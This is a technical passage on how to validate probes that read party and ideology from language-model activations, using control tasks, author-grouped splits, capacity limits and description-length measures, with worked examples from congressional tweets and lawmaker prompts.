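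Tam's probe of congressional tweets cannot yet separate party from ideology, because its labels record only party. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which uses the same probe, reports an average score of -0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. If each party had the same number of tweets, slightly more than half of the variance in scores would be within the parties. Some of that variance may reflect ideology, and some may reflect the tweet's topic or noise. Since the data set includes each author's Twitter handle, a researcher could average the scores by author and compare the averages with DW-NOMINATE scores within each party.

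Studies that ask a language model for ideology scores, without a probe, do report within-party results. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had ChatGPT compare US senators in pairs and turned its answers into a ranking scale. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) elicited scores from a GPT model and found correlations of 0.97 overall, and 0.83 and 0.72 within the parties. It attributes much of the overall correlation to how easy it is to separate the parties.

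These results make it plausible that other language models encode differences within parties, but they are not evidence about the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model. They also show that an overall correlation reveals little about differences within parties. If party explains 90 per cent of the variance, raising the average within-party correlation from zero to 0.74 raises the overall correlation only from 0.90 to about 0.97.

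Probes for parliaments with more parties need the same check. If k parties of equal size do not overlap in ideology, party accounts for 1 − 1/k² of the variance in members' ranks, or 94 per cent with four parties. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 between a language model's predictions and vote-based scores for Swiss members of parliament, but the model captured differences among Social Democrats less well than those within other party blocs. Nourji's probes for the European Parliament would need a shuffle within political groups.

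Even a probe that passed a within-party shuffle might be tracking party loyalty. Poole and Rosenthal describe their main dimension as running from strong loyalty to one party, through weak loyalty to either, to strong loyalty to the other. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) used simulated legislatures to argue that party polarisation can make members' preferences look simpler than they are. A Republican with a DW-NOMINATE score near zero may hold moderate views or just vote against the party unusually often, and shuffling the scores cannot separate the two.

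## Building a control task from politicians, outlets or topics

A control task gives all texts by one author the same random label, so unlike shuffling labels text by text, it can expose a probe that relies on author identity and memorised party labels.

### The original control task for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed control tasks for probes of grammar. A part-of-speech probe reads the activation at a word and predicts whether the word is a noun, verb or something else. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe could learn a dictionary of words and tags even if the activations held nothing about grammar beyond each word's identity.

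A control task replaces the real labels with labels that only such a dictionary could reproduce. It has two requirements:

- **Structure:** the label depends only on the word type, meaning the word as an entry in the vocabulary, whatever sentence it appears in.
- **Randomness:** the label of each type is drawn at random, independently of every other type.

If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, for example, every "run" in the training and test data counts as an adjective. Hewitt and Liang drew from the 45 real tags at roughly their real frequencies, then trained the same kind of probe on both tasks:

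selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

A probe can predict the random label of a word that is absent from its training data only at chance. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words whose type also occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Their second task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They used rules because sentences differ in length, so a fixed position would not work as a label.

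Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For dependencies, the linear probe's counterpart is a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words. These are the accuracies with default settings, in per cent:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
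| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | -0.7 |
| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The paper's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but that figure is for a version trained with dropout, a form of regularisation.

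On parts of speech, the multilayer probes beat the linear probe by only a tenth of a point. That advantage could easily come from memorising words, since the multilayer probes also reproduce about 93 per cent of the random labels. The linear probe gets 71 per cent of them right, so it can memorise a good deal too.

Later work on a transformer found a wider gap. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023), a multilayer probe of RoBERTa scored 96 per cent on parts of speech and 63 per cent on the control task.

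Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A political probe might likewise score slightly higher at one layer because that layer makes authors easier to recognise.

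### Replacing words with authors, outlets or issues

A type in a control task can be anything that recurs in the data and that a probe might recognise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses pairs and triples of consecutive tokens. For political texts, the type could be the author, the outlet, a hashtag, an issue, or a combination such as author and issue. Aduah and Meyer (2025), however, in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, consider control tasks inapplicable to labels for whole texts, because the random labels belong to words.

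The type should predict much of the real label, because otherwise there is no shortcut to test. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, omits a control task, arguing that its probe could not infer the answer from token identity alone. In congressional tweets, by contrast, the author completely determines the party label.

A researcher can build the control task as follows.

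1. Choose the type. Authors suit tweets, and outlets suit news articles. Issues suit data in which one party writes much more than the other about, say, climate or border security.
2. Draw one random party for each type. Permuting the real parties across authors keeps the number of Republicans and Democrats the same. Permuting them only among authors with similar numbers of tweets also roughly preserves the balance across tweets. For ideology scores, permute the scores across authors.
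3. Give every text the label of its type. Texts with several hashtags or issues need a rule, and the simplest is to leave them out.
4. Divide the texts so that every type appears in both the training and the test data.
5. Train the same probe on the new labels, with the same search over layers and settings and the same amount of training. Starace and colleagues, for example, stopped the control probe after as many updates as the real one.
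6. Repeat with fresh random labels, average the control scores, and subtract that average from the real score.

With two parties of equal size, about half the authors will keep their real party in any draw. This doesn't help a probe that uses only partisan content, because the other half are assigned the wrong party, so the content predicts the assigned party no better than chance.

A single draw can still resemble the real labels by chance. The correlation between random and real labels has a standard error of about 0.04 with 500 authors but 0.30 with 12 outlets, so a study with few outlets needs many more draws.

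How large selectivity can be depends on the measure. If AUC falls to chance on the control task, selectivity is at most 0.5. R² has no lower limit, and Wang and colleagues report selectivities above 1 for some numerical labels, which can only happen when the control probe predicts worse than always guessing the average would.

### Data in which each type appears once

Each lawmaker appears only once in the prompts of Kim and colleagues, so giving each lawmaker a random score is the same as an ordinary shuffle of the scores. Even a probe that could memorise a great deal would, on average, perform only at chance on the unseen names, so selectivity could not reveal its capacity to memorise.

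This is easy to miss because some descriptions of control tasks leave out the type. Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each question in a test set one fixed random answer from A to D and treated above-chance accuracy as a sign of probe capacity. If each question supplies one activation and the probe is tested on questions it wasn't trained on, accuracy should stay near 25 per cent whatever the probe's capacity. This is a valid shuffled-label baseline, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorises types.

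A researcher could turn the lawmaker prompts into a real control task by writing several prompts per person, for example on 20 different issues, and putting some of each person's prompts in both the training and test sets. The control score would probably be very high, because every prompt contains the person's name, but it would only confirm that activations reveal names, which is not in doubt. Kim and colleagues already use a more useful split, with different people in training and testing.

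A control task that uses a broader type, such as a lawmaker's state, can still test for a specific shortcut in the data. Suppose all lawmakers from a state share one random score, and each state has lawmakers in both the training and test halves. A control probe can then predict the test scores only by inferring the state from the lawmaker's name. If it does well, the real probe could be using geography too.

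### Holding out whole authors or outlets

A grouped split tests the probe only on people it has not seen in training, so the probe cannot rely on memorizing each author's party. A control task needs the same authors in both the training and test data, because random labels for held-out authors are impossible to predict and the control score falls to chance.

News articles show how much a grouped split can change a result. For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. The website AllSides had rated each article left, centre or right, and only 3.1 per cent of the articles had a different rating from their outlet. The researchers removed author and outlet names from the text, then trained classifiers on two splits of the data.

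Both divisions used the same 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, but only the ordinary division made other articles from those outlets available for training. The accuracy of BERT, an early transformer, fell from 79.8 per cent in the ordinary division to 36.8 per cent in the grouped one. Always choosing the most common rating would have done better, at 41.7 per cent. The accuracy of an older type of network fell from 66.2 to 32.3 per cent.

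Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published an article. It was correct 80.1 per cent of the time, even though explicit names had been removed. Writing style and subject matter evidently identify an outlet well enough that a model could use them instead of the outlet's politics.

Some ideological signal carried over to new outlets. Accuracy in the grouped division rose to 51.4 per cent when the researchers began by training BERT to place articles with the same rating close together, even if they came from different outlets.

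Training changed all 110 million of BERT's parameters, so these classifiers are not probes. A linear probe on frozen activations is less able to learn outlets, so its score may fall less. The grouped result is also less precise than 1,200 test articles would suggest. Each outlet supplies a twelfth of the test set, so replacing one outlet could move the accuracy by as much as eight points.

Tweets should be assigned to folds by person rather than by account, because a member may have both an official and a campaign account. Each fold should contain similar shares of both parties. Margins of error should come from resampling members instead of single tweets.

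The same method works for other groups. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) compares training and test sets that share news events with sets that do not. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves whole types of scenario out of training. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question in the same fold, because activations from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. A political study could hold out every tweet about abortion and test whether a probe trained on other issues still separates the parties.

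### Author recognition in Tam's probe

Tam trained logistic regression probes on tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam chose layer 18 because it was a suitable place to steer the model, not because of its score. Its AUC was 0.945, slightly below the last layer's, so picking the best of many layers did not inflate the result.

The paper mentions neither shuffled labels nor a split by author. With so many tweets, the second omission matters more. If Tam's five cross-validation folds divide tweets at random, nearly every author in a test fold also has tweets in the training folds. The small drop to 0.935 under cross-validation then shows that the probe did not memorise individual tweets, but it doesn't rule out that the probe relies on cues to who wrote them.

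A linear probe of this size has enough coefficients to learn a label for each author. The activation has 4,096 numbers, and far fewer than 4,096 people sat in Congress during those years. If the authors' average activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a probe can put each average on either side of its boundary, even when the party labels are random. An author control task would test whether the probe can also classify single tweets this way, which depends on how widely each author's tweets scatter around the average.

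Tam also tried a simpler direction, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one, which reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that the partisan representation has several dimensions. The gap may also arise because the trained probe can adjust its coefficients to individual authors, which a difference between two averages can hardly do. But the trained probe also accounts for correlations among the 4,096 numbers, which is a legitimate advantage, so the gap alone can't show which explanation is right.

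The model's own answers were right 64.4 per cent of the time. Author recognition might also explain part of the gap between their accuracy and the probe's, because the probe had probably trained on hundreds of tweets by the same person.

Some of Tam's evidence favours political content. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five of the ten most heavily weighted features each responded almost only to one party's tweets and had a recognisable theme. One responded to tweets about voting rights, and Democrats wrote all 30 of the tweets that activated it most. Tam does not report how many people wrote them, so a few members who post constantly about voting rights could account for the feature.

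A grouped split and an author control task would both take little extra work, because Tam has already extracted the activations and the Twitter handles identify the authors.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose three probes of congressional tweets each reach an AUC of 0.94 when tweets by the same authors appear in training and testing. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Probe | Ordinary split | Grouped split | Author control task | Selectivity |
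|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Probe A can barely recover random author labels, and it scores almost as well on new authors as on those in its training data. Its score therefore comes from something that members of a party share.

Probe B recovers the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Its score drops to 0.66 on new authors, so most of its margin over guessing depended on being tested on people who were also in its training data. A researcher could still report that party is decodable for unseen authors, but the score to report would be 0.66.

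Probe C has the same selectivity as probe B but works almost perfectly on new authors, so a researcher who judged it by selectivity alone would reject a good probe. Its activations make authors easy to recognise and also contain partisan information that applies to other people.

The control task measures how much author recognition could contribute to a score, and the grouped split measures how well the probe does without it. If a researcher wants to claim that a probe detects party and has time for only one, the grouped split is the better choice. The control task is more useful for learning why a grouped score fell. A high control score suggests author recognition, while a low one suggests another cause, such as unusual authors in the test folds.

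### Control scores also depend on the activations

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This is true of the random labels, which the language model has never encountered. But before the probe can apply the label for a word or an author, it has to identify that word or author from the activation, which is much easier with some activations than with others.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered the problem with a new kind of probe. They put a series of trainable vectors in front of the input and had GPT-2 produce the part-of-speech tag itself, without a separate classifier. They compared this prompt-based probe with a multilayer and a linear probe, then repeated the control task on a GPT-2 with random weights:

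| Probe | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

The prompt-based probe has the lowest selectivity of the three. But when GPT-2's weights were random, its accuracy on the control task was barely above the 6.58 per cent that comes from always guessing the most common label. If control accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity, it would have been about the same for both versions of GPT-2. Li and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the representation.

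Hewitt and Liang note that a probe must identify a word before it can assign its control-task label, and they use this to explain why selectivity differs between ELMo's layers. On this reading, selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations. It therefore cannot rank probes by capacity alone, and a low value does not show that the activations lack information about the real task.

Published interpretations of low selectivity differ. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained multilayer probes on a task about the colours of objects. For one Llama model, the right answer was among the probe's top ten 82.4 per cent of the time, but the control probe reached 88.2 per cent. The control task prevented a false claim of success for all six models in the study. The paper also takes the result as strong evidence that the information cannot be decoded. Barez and colleagues conclude only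 that low selectivity leaves the source of the probe's score unknown. Their reading is safer, because a probe like C in the invented example would also fail such a test.

Even simple probes can have negative selectivity. Wang and colleagues used linear probes on two sizes of the Pythia language model, and selectivity stayed below zero for two properties of sentence structure. An author control task could produce the same result for a subtle political label if the writer's identity is easier to decode from the activations than the writer's ideology.

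### The information-theoretic dispute

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues challenged the distinction behind control tasks, between what a representation contains and what a probe learns. They proposed a control function, which keeps the labels and changes the representation. For words, it replaces the activation, which reflects the whole sentence, with a fixed vector for the word type. The baseline is then the information that word identity alone gives about the label.

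Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They start from the probe's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct labels. With T for the label and R for the activation,

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known. The mutual information, I(T;R), is how much the activation reduces that uncertainty. KL is the extra loss from the probe's probabilities differing from the true ones. A low loss can therefore mean that the activation is informative or that the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

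Selectivity can also be measured with losses, as the control loss minus the real loss. Writing C for the control label, and assuming that both tasks have the same mix of labels, the difference is

I(T;R) − I(C;R) + (KL for the control task − KL for the real task)

Zhu and Rudzicz treat the control labels as independent of the activations, so the mutual information between them, I(C;R), is zero. Selectivity then equals the information the activations carry about the real label, plus an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, one for each task. The error is small if the probe fits both tasks equally well, but nobody can calculate either term. Control functions have an error of the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz consider them equivalent to control tasks when the randomisation is good.

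The independence assumption suits labels shuffled one example at a time, but not a control task, where the type determines the label and the activation may reveal the type. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that I(C;R) can be large. If activations identify the author of every tweet perfectly, and the parties are balanced, I(T;R) and I(C;R) are both one bit. Their difference is then zero, however much information about ideology the activations contain.

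The experimental support for equivalence is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each method. The Spearman correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one method gives correlations about as low. A researcher could easily choose a different probe depending on which method they used.

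Control functions do not solve the problem for congressional tweets. If each activation were replaced with a vector that only identifies the author, a probe could still predict the party, because each author has one party. A probe on the real activations could never beat that baseline, even if they encoded ideology in great detail. When labels belong to authors, researchers have to test the probe on authors who are not in its training data.

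## Limiting what the probe can learn by itself

A probe can memorise authors only if it has enough capacity to fit many labellings of the same activations. Researchers can limit that capacity, and for a linear probe they can also calculate it.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2ᴺ ways to assign two parties to N people. A linear probe fits one of these labellings perfectly if a flat boundary through the origin of activation space leaves all the Democrats on one side and all the Republicans on the other. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the labellings that have such a boundary. If each activation has d numbers and the activations are in general position, so that no d of them are linearly dependent, the count is

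C(N, d) = 2 · Σ(k=0 to d−1) binom(N − 1, k)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds people one at a time. If a boundary that fits a labelling of the first N people can also pass through the next person's activation, tilting it slightly either way gives that person either party, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise only one party is possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the doubling happens for C(N, d − 1) labellings, and C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1). Repeating this step gives the formula. In two dimensions, a boundary exists for 6 of the 8 labellings of three people and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

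A linear probe can separate every labelling of N people when N is at most d, the number of values it reads for each person, and exactly half of the labellings when N is 2d. The share drops quickly beyond that. For an attention head with 128 values, it is 50 per cent at 256 people and about 0.02 per cent at 320.

This table shows the formula's results for the lawmaker prompts of Kim and colleagues and for Tam's tweets, where four of five folds give about 152,000 training examples. The third column gives a rough calculation for a least-squares probe trained on random party labels.

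| Training data and activation | Random labellings with a perfect boundary | Training accuracy on random labels | Held-out accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 lawmakers, head of 128 numbers | 11% | about 82% | 50% |
| 276 lawmakers, layer of 4,096 numbers | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 152,000 tweets, layer of 4,096 numbers | practically 0% | about 57% | 50% |

The 11 per cent figure is for a probe without an intercept, as in Kim and colleagues' equation. With an intercept, the boundary need not pass through the origin, which adds one term to the sum and raises the share to 14 per cent. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this longer sum as an upper limit for any set of points, even one that is not in general position.

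Real activations may fall well below the limit. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They show that the number of separable labellings then depends on how many dimensions the data span. If the 276 activations spanned only 100 of a head's 128 dimensions, at most a few labellings in a million would be separable.

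The last row of the table applies only to labels drawn separately for each tweet. Tam's probe could still have memorised authors, since there were far fewer than 4,096 of them.

### Why a perfect fit says nothing about held-out people

A probe trained on a full layer can fit any labelling of 276 lawmakers, so its training score would be the same for labels assigned by coin flip as for their real parties.

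Cover's proof also shows that perfectly fitting the training data may not determine a new lawmaker's party. If one of the perfectly fitting boundaries passes through the new lawmaker's activation, the training data are consistent with either party. Averaged over all separable labellings, the probability of this is C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d), which is about 81 per cent for 276 lawmakers and a 128-number head, and 100 per cent for a full layer.

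Ridge regression selects one of the possible boundaries by penalising large coefficients. The resulting probe can work well on new people if ideology lies along directions in which the activations vary strongly. A probe with more coefficients than training examples can therefore have a high held-out score. That score is as valid as a smaller probe's and needs the same baselines.

### Ways to limit capacity

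The ridge penalty limits a probe gradually. The activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the penalty multiplies the fitted coefficient along direction j by

sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)

where sⱼ² is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. Directions with little variation shrink most. The sum of these factors is the effective number of coefficients, which is more informative than λ because λ = 1 may be a heavy penalty for one head and a negligible one for a layer with larger activations.

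The penalty doesn't change the count in Cover's theorem, because making all the coefficients smaller leaves every person on the same side of the boundary. It changes which boundary the probe tends to find. Other methods restrict the boundaries themselves:

- **Fewer dimensions.** The researcher projects the activations onto their main directions of variation, calculated on the training fold alone. With 20 dimensions in place of 128, almost no random labelling of 276 lawmakers has a perfect boundary.
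- **A rank limit** forces a probe with many outputs to compute them from a few shared directions. It does nothing for an ordinary linear ideology probe, which has one output and therefore rank 1 already.
- **A smaller hidden layer** does a similar job in a non-linear probe.

Early stopping ends training before the probe has fitted the rarer patterns. Dropout sets random parts of the input or hidden layer to zero during training. A researcher can also use fewer training examples, on the theory that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions.

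Hewitt and Liang measured how such limits change the real and control scores of their grammar probes. These are accuracies in per cent, before and after each change:

| Change | Probe and task | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 10 | Linear, parts of speech | 97.2 → 97.0 | 71.2 → 64.0 |
| 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3 → 97.2 | 92.8 → 80.6 |
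| 40% dropout | One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3 → 97.5 | 92.8 → 93.4 |
| 40% dropout | Bilinear, dependencies | 89.0 → 90.4 | 82.4 → 73.7 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | One hidden layer, dependencies | 92.3 → 90.5 | 93.0 → 84.3 |

Weight decay penalises large coefficients, much like ridge regression. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorisation by 12 points and accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, made the same probe slightly better at memorising. Early stopping hardly affected selectivity on parts of speech but improved it for the multilayer probes on dependencies. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech but substantially reduced accuracy on the real dependency task.

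These results came from word-level tasks, so the best settings will not carry over to political ideology. Researchers should rerun the control task after each change, because a method that narrows the gap between training and test scores may still leave the probe able to memorise types. In tweet data, capping the number of tweets per author limits this memorisation more directly than cutting the total number of tweets.

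### Choosing the limit without using the test set

Every penalty, hidden-layer size or head that a researcher compares on the test data gives luck another chance to raise the score. Nested cross-validation avoids this:

1. Set aside one fold of people for testing.
2. Divide the remaining people into inner folds, and use only these to compare heads, penalties and probe sizes.
3. Retrain the best combination on everyone outside the test fold, and score it once on the test fold.
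4. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test set, and average the scores.

If the 552 lawmakers are split into two halves, five inner folds would leave about 221 people for each training run in step 2. For tweets, both the inner and outer folds should keep each author's texts together. If the researcher wants a setting with high selectivity, the control scores used to choose it should also come from the inner folds.

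*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* used the simpler version of this procedure, which is possible with large data sets. For each estimate, Pimentel and his co-authors trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its loss on a separate test set. Hewitt and Liang picked their settings by hand and reported accuracies on the development set, which may slightly overstate how well the tuned probes perform.

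### Linear and non-linear probes of lawmakers

Kim and colleagues compared seven penalties. These are the Spearman correlations of the best head at each setting:

| Model | λ = 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
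| Vicuna-7b | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.845 |

Vicuna did marginally better at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1, the value used in the study, but each model's scores vary by less than 0.02 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1,000. Tuning the penalty is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

As the penalty grows, the probe stops correcting for correlations among the 128 numbers, and its coefficients approach a simple sum of the activations, each weighted by the person's ideology score. If a penalty of 1,000 is large relative to these activations, the score at that penalty means that even this crude direction ranks lawmakers almost as well as the best probe. On Tam's tweets, by contrast, the difference between the party averages did much worse than the trained probe.

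Kim and colleagues also trained probes with one hidden layer. The best heads gave these correlations:

| Model | Linear | One hidden layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | +0.001 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | −0.008 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | +0.011 |

They take this as support for the hypothesis that language models represent ideology linearly, which they define as a linear probe predicting ideology accurately and a more flexible probe doing no better. The evidence fits that definition reasonably well, but it would be stronger if they had reported the size of the flexible probe's hidden layer and how they regularised the probe. With 100 hidden units, for instance, the flexible probe would have 13,001 parameters to learn from 276 people, and it might miss a non-linear pattern for lack of data.

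When linear and nonlinear probes score equally, we learn about the form of the information but not its content. If a head encodes only party, its activations form two clusters, which a linear probe can separate as well as a nonlinear one. Both probes would also score equally if the head encoded how often a name appears near the word "Republican", because they would use the same cue.

### The case for the most powerful probe

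*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the preference for simple probes. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between a label and an activation. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data is never lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known, so subtracting that loss from H(T), the uncertainty before the activation is known, gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the property or the probe learned it poses a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn to predict the label from information the activations contain.

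The paper also objects to penalising memorisation, because memorisation is part of knowing a language. A lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at looking things up. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless recommend using a control, rather than raw loss, to choose probes.

The paper accepts that the argument for powerful probes has an awkward consequence. If every sentence produces different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the language model. In the lawmaker prompts, a perfect probe could recover each name from the activation and map it to the person's voting record. It would score 1 on any network that gave each name a different activation.

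Real probes fall short of this because they learn from limited data. The paper's experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than the word alone, yet the estimated gain in part-of-speech information over fastText was negative in six of eleven languages, including −4.2 per cent in Turkish. Pimentel and his co-authors conclude that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract the information, and concede that simple probes may reveal something about this.

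The choice of probe for political ideology should depend on the claim being made. Monitoring slant in generated text requires whichever probe predicts best on new authors and topics, while steering a model by adding a direction to its activations requires evidence that a linear probe works. With 276 training examples, both aims may lead to the same probe, since extra capacity can lower the held-out score, as it did slightly for Mistral.

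### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise in *Pareto Probing*. They train many probes, plot each one's accuracy against its complexity, and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the result in one number, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it without the curve.

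A linear probe's complexity can be measured by the rank of its coefficient matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A third measure, which also works for non-linear probes, is the probe's accuracy on its own training data after the labels are shuffled. A shuffled-label baseline instead scores the probe on held-out examples.

Their experiments show why simplicity can't be the only criterion for choosing a probe. With the simplest probes, a vector that only identified the word was the best input for part-of-speech labelling. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity measured by the nuclear norm. A dictionary that gave each word its usual tag was already 86 per cent accurate in English, so context could add little.

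Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover a whole sentence's grammatical structure, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word-identity vectors. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

Predicting the party of a tweet by a familiar author is similarly easy, because a dictionary of authors and their parties solves the task completely. Predicting party for unfamiliar authors is harder, and so is ranking lawmakers within their party.

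For a political version of the plot, the fit to shuffled training labels is a better measure of complexity than the rank or the nuclear norm, since it puts linear and non-linear probes on the same scale. For a probe with one output, the rank is always 1 and the nuclear norm is just the length of the coefficient vector, which depends on the scale of the activations. The horizontal axis would show this fit, and the vertical axis could show the AUC on unseen authors for tweets or the within-party correlation for lawmakers.

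## Measuring description length instead of accuracy

Description length combines how well a probe predicts and how hard it was to learn into one number, measured in bits. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed it as a replacement for probe accuracy in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has all the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits needed is the *codelength*. If the activations make a lawmaker's party easy to predict, the receiver can work out most labels after seeing a few of them. Otherwise the sender has to send nearly all of them. In practice, the researcher calculates the codelength from the probe's losses.

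### Turning predictions into bits

The simplest code, the *uniform code*, ignores the activations. With K possible labels, each label takes log₂ K bits, so n labels take n log₂ K bits. Party has two values, so the labels of 552 lawmakers take 552 bits.

If the sender and receiver share a trained probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The total is

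L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the probe's cross-entropy loss added up over the examples. Most software calculates this loss with natural logarithms, so the researcher has to divide it by 0.693 to get bits.

The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, and sending one directly can take more bits than it saves. At eight bits each, the 128 coefficients of a linear probe on one Llama-2 head take 1,024 bits, almost twice as many as sending 552 party labels without a probe. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid this overhead.

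### The online code

In the *online code*, which some papers call the prequential code, the receiver trains the probe too:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the data into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
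4. They repeat step 3 until the last block.

If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, and the last ends at n, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. *Compression* is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength. At 1, the activations have saved nothing. Below 1, the probe has made the message longer.

The code is short if the probe predicts well after few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the code length includes no penalty for complexity itself, because the sender never transmits the probe. A complex probe lengthens the code only if it predicts the early blocks badly.

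Voita and Titov estimate the description length of the probe by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data from the online codelength. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this difference is the area between the curve of loss against the number of training examples and the curve's final level. The link between this area and the size of the trained probe was only an intuition until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the area is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, measured relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

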